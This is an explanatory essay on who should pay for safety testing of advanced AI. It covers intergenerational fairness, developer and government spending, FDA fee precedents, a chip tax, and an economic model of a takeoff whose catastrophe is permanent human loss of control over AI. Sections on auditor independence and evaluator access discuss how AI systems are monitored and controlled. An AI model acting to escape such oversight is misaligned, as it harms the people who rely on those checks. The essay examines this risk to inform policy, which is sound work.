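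He still supports buying out powerful opponents of climate action if nothing else works, though he finds it repugnant. But he doesn't think everyone has to gain. Countries introduced universal suffrage even though it wasn't in everybody's interest, because enough powerful people and organisations supported it. Governments can also threaten companies with stricter laws, which lowers the price of buying them out. If he is right, A can require testing even when some living people lose by it, and there is less need to promise anybody full compensation.

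### When different people are born

If a government delays the release of a powerful AI system by six months, some people will take different jobs, move to different cities and meet different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway will have children at different times. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, so she is a different person. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the delay. Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

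If A skips the testing and people in C's time have hard but worthwhile lives, they cannot complain that A made them worse off, because they would never have been born if A had done the testing. The same reasoning weakens A's claim to payment from C just as much. C's gain of 200 units from testing in the example is a difference between two separate groups of people, so nobody in C has moved from the worse position to the better one.

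Broome distinguishes duties of justice, which people owe to particular individuals, from duties of beneficence, which are duties to make the world better. According to Ferret Mas, he concluded in his 2012 book *Climate Matters* that governments setting large-scale climate policy have only duties of beneficence towards people not yet born. Ferret Mas notes that this fits badly with Broome and Foley's later claim that the injustice remains after victims have paid. If governments cannot be unjust to people who would otherwise not exist, it is hard to see what injustice towards them remains.

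There are several ways around the problem. Rendall suggests imagining later people as unborn souls who know they will live in whatever future they negotiate. They would want testing, and they could agree to pay for part of it. Ferret Mas instead holds that a world is better if generations are equal and everyone has enough, whoever lives in it. On either view, A has reason to protect the people of 2080 without knowing who they will be, and to avoid leaving them a crushing debt.

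The problem is also smaller for a 30-year loan than for a 300-year one. Many of the taxpayers who will repay the shorter loan have already been born, so the delay cannot change who they are. A child who is five today can benefit from testing and later help pay for it through taxes.

### Can people owe something for existing?

The hardest case is extinction. If testing prevents it, everyone born afterwards exists only because humanity survived, and under a strict beneficiary-pays rule they might owe an enormous amount. Some philosophers think bringing a person into existence can benefit her if her life is good. Others reply that a benefit must make someone better off than she would otherwise have been, and a person who never exists is not badly off.

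Even if existing is a benefit, people probably don't owe money for it. If a couple spend their savings on fertility treatment and have a daughter, she may be grateful and may help look after them when they are old, but she does not owe them the cost of the treatment. She did not ask for it, and her parents chose it for their own reasons. A life is also worth so much to the person living it that there would be no sensible limit on the price. An earlier generation could charge its descendants nearly everything they had and claim they still owed more.

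Leaving out the value of existing changes the shares considerably. Suppose 150 of C's 200 units come from avoiding extinction and the other 50 come from testing methods that C uses to protect people who are already alive. If only those 50 count, the benefits to A, B and C are 30, 70 and 50, so they would pay 20, 46.7 and 33.3 units. C would pay half as much as before.

Charging people according to their ability to pay avoids the difficulty, because an income tax applies to anyone who earns, however they came to exist. In the example, C would still pay 50 units because it is the richest. If C turned out to be poor, it would owe less, even though its people would not have been born without the testing.

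## Who among the living should pay first?

Someone alive today has to pay first, whatever later generations end up paying. Developers, their customers, taxpayers, philanthropists and foreign governments could all share the initial cost. Who pays affects how carefully companies build their systems and how freely testers can report bad results.

### Who pays now

Developers pay for much of the testing and disclose little about its cost. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share sale gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

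The best public figure covers only computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true share may be higher.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that spending. If all the rest went to research and the July share was typical, safety work used roughly $390 million of computing in those six months. The real figure could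 be lower, because the rest also includes free users and the company's internal use.

Besides testing, safety work includes research into how models reason and how to stop people misusing them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which rates eight leading developers, treats testing separately, with six survey questions on outside testing before release and nine on general safety practices, frameworks and teams. The reviewers found critical gaps in how the industry manages risk.

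Governments started with much smaller sums. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission set aside about €46.5 million for its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. These are starting sums from different years, and they cover far more than testing. But one developer may now spend more on computing for safety in six months than all four combined.

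Safety research is still a small share of what developers spend on research. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible the following year.

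### Five possible payers

| Who pays first | Why it might be fair | Effect on incentives | Risk to the tester's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They create the risk and profit from the release | Dangerous systems become more expensive to build | High if the developer chooses and pays the tester |
| Customers | They use the system and gain from its safety | Developers feel pressure only if customers can go elsewhere | Testers may face complaints about prices and delays |
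| Taxpayers | Testing also protects people who never use AI | Developers have little reason to build safer systems | Ministers can cut the budget or protect national companies |
| Philanthropists | They give voluntarily and can afford it | Governments may leave the work to them | A few donors set the priorities, and some own AI shares |
| Other states | Testing protects their citizens too | Each state may wait for the others | Foreign funders may have rival companies to protect |

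Under the principle that those who create a risk should pay, developers would pay first, but a developer can pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices, or leave it to its investors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its investors would have covered any extra testing that it didn't charge to customers.

Governments may also become developers. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) considers who would pay to train future models if costs keep rising, and public money is one possibility. If a government paid for the training, a rule that developers pay for testing would leave taxpayers paying for the tests.

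A tester's independence may depend as much on who chooses the tester as on who provides the money. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as meeting the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a common pool without choosing who tests them.

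Even a tester funded by others depends on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and is funded mainly by donations, reviewed part of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the assessment relied heavily on non-public evidence. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, but readers cannot check that evidence themselves.

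Philanthropy could soon bring in much larger sums. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. Spending 1% of it a year on testing would provide about $480 million. But if the fund kept its shares, they could lose value if a failed test delayed an Anthropic release. Public equity stakes create a similar conflict of interest.

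### What drug companies' fees bought

Drug companies have paid regulators for safety checks for decades. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply to sell a new drug. The FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers and promised in return to finish most reviews by a deadline. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

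Patients got new drugs sooner, as median review times for ordinary ones roughly halved in the first decade. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years.

There is less agreement on whether the reviews became less careful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose from 3.1% to 3.5%, a difference of only a few drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found a clearer pattern in drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, which were more likely to leave the market later, or to need a serious new warning, than drugs it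 approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If their finding is right, the problem is the deadline more than the fee, and a government could charge AI developers for tests without promising to finish by a certain date.

Companies also gained influence over the regulator. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. AI testers could be more exposed to such pressure, because the FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies while only a handful build the most advanced AI. If each of five developers provided a fifth of a tester's income, the tester could hardly afford to lose one. The law should therefore require developers to pay the fee whatever the tests find. Another useful safeguard comes from American drug law, which lets the FDA use the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's tax funding above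 a minimum, so lawmakers can't simply replace taxes with fees.

Large developers could easily afford such a fee. Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it brings in the fee for a drug application in less than an hour. A small company might struggle to pay, which is why the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

### A tax on AI chips

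Jones ends his study of safety spending by asking, but not answering, whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

Revenue from such a tax would grow with the industry. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. A 1% tax on that spending would have raised about $14 million in the first of those quarters and $56 million in the last. A tax on chips alone would need a higher rate to raise as much, because that computing and infrastructure spending also covers buildings and electricity. The money would pass through the treasury, so no developer could punish a tester by ending its contract.

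However, a chip tax would also fall on many companies that build nothing dangerous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A hospital that runs a small model to read X-rays would help pay for testing systems it never uses. This is reasonable if the tax funds protection for everyone, but less so if it funds checks on one company's product.

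The tax would do little to change how developers use their chips, because it makes a chip more expensive whether the developer uses it to build a more powerful model or to test one. A rebate for safety work would favour testing, but it would also give companies a reason to relabel other research as safety. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who show that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless may pay the tax and release the model anyway.

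Much of the spending is already under contract. Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion over the next decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express. If a government introduced a tax now, those contracts would determine whether Anthropic or its suppliers paid it. Companies could also build new data centres in countries without the tax.

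### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

When chips are in short supply, a developer can't immediately buy more, so it has to take any extra computing power for safety from something else. Gan compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from making AI more capable.

His model follows one company through an 18-month takeoff, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the danger at any moment is

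(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly risk of having AI at its current level, *k* is the risk from each further step in ability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from then on. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time to build up *S* before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also exposes people to *h* for longer.

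A regulator limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, they give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that each additional chip is worth less to customers than the one before, so losing 11.5% of the service frees about 22% of their computing power. Their share of all computing power falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%.

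Suppose the company then wants one more percentage point for safety. Taking it from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because it delays the end of the takeoff by about three days and gives safety work more time. The delay also makes customers wait three days longer for the finished AI. How much the wait hurts them depends on what happens to the research chips after capability research ends.

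| Customers' share of computing power after the takeoff | Cost to customers of using research chips, compared with using their own | Cheaper source of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 68% higher | Customers |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 6% lower | Capability research |

Taking the point from research is worthwhile if it raises customers' losses by less than 25%. Taking it from research is as good as taking it from customers when customers end up with 63.5% of the computing power. Above that share, customers lose so much from a delay that it is better to take their chips during the takeoff.

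### Paying for safety early

Extra safety work also lowers the risk more if the company does it early. If the company holds the safety share at 14.8% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Suppose it instead gives safety 25.8% until AI has covered the first 30% of the distance to the final level, and then returns to 5%. Customers lose the same amount of service overall, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 52%. A finer schedule with 12 stages lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

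Starting early helps because safety knowledge protects against every later danger. Customers also lose less service early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models. Letting the company also cut capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

These are scenario results, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. He therefore assumes that safety research works well. He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version where the danger continues afterwards and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a steady programme of extra safety work still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

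The advice to start early can also fail if safety work becomes more than about three times as productive during the takeoff. This could happen, since Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have a sufficiently capable system to study. A company also can't test a model before building it, so the early money would have to go into test methods and safeguards, with enough left over for the tests themselves.

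### Could the answer change?

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse Gan's answer about who should pay. In the main case, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers once that research uses more than 64% of the total, even if customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show at least 73% going to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety should come from slower capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%. The 2025 figure was 62%, which would have meant taking the computing power from customers if they could use all the freed chips.

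The answer also changes as safety takes more computing power. If customers have to give up more than about 30% of their service during the takeoff, each remaining chip is so valuable to them that slowing research does less harm than taking another.

In Gan's model, there are no prices, and customers contribute by getting less service. But he cites estimates that a 1% rise in price lowers demand for AI models' output by slightly more than 1%. If every leading developer cut its service by 10%, prices would therefore rise by almost 10% and revenue would barely fall, so customers would bear nearly the whole cost. A developer that cut service alone would lose customers to its rivals, so a regulator who wants customers to pay has to apply the rule to the whole industry.

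### Waiting for another country to pay

Suppose a testing programme costs 100 units and is worth 30 units to each of five countries. It is worth running, because the total benefit is 150, but no country would pay for it alone. If four countries paid 25 units each, they would each gain 5, while the fifth would gain 30 without paying, so each country would prefer to let the others pay. Blomquist and colleagues see this free-rider problem in AI safety.

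A great power might still pay alone, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may push one another to race, which would undo some of the benefit. They don't want shared responsibility to excuse the leading developers and states, which have most of the power to make AI safe. They also don't want safety rules to stop poorer countries from using AI to develop. Equal contributions would therefore be unfair, since many countries only use systems built elsewhere.

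Governments sometimes solve a free-rider problem by forming a club in which only paying members get the benefit, as satellite networks can do. A club that kept its safety methods secret would defeat its own purpose, because a dangerous system in a non-member country could harm members too. It would be better to share the methods and make non-members pay another way, such as by requiring developers everywhere to pass the club's tests before selling to members' citizens. The developers would then pay up front, and people in other countries would also get safer systems.

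Sharing can be risky too. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may hesitate to give it to a rival. Similarly, in Gan's model, if a fifth of each unit of safety computing also speeds up capability research, an auditor who checks only the official shares will underestimate how fast the company's capability research is progressing.

A country can also benefit at others' expense by speeding up while they slow down. Gan limits each delay to 12 months because, in his scenario, a rival needs about a year to catch up. Taking chips from customers causes no such delay, so a government that fears foreign competition may prefer it, even when slowing capability research would be a smaller sacrifice.

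### Who pays under the 2026 arrangements

Under the main promises made in 2026, developers pay much of the initial cost. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that September, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions. The companies' own teams make the controls work, independent auditors assess the controls, and a board committee oversees the results. Gan notes that the accord doesn't require a particular amount of computing power for safety or specify whether it should come from customers or capability research. If each company chooses and pays its auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the factory auditors in Gujarat.

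Anthropic has made a more specific promise. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and see much the same information as its internal risk teams. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes their access but not who will pay them. OpenAI has also promised deep access in its agreements with four outside evaluators. In both cases, the developer bears the cost of hosting the evaluators, even if somebody else pays their salaries.

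Companies are less willing to bear the larger costs alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This is understandable, since evaluators cost a company far less than falling behind its rivals. But if every developer waits for the others, companies that make voluntary promises will fund inspections but not the delay that a bad result might require.

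Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. Two California bills from 2025 show what rules for evaluators might look like. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, pay a fee and avoid conflicts of interest. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which would give them a reason to pay for the checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier unless the state assigned one.
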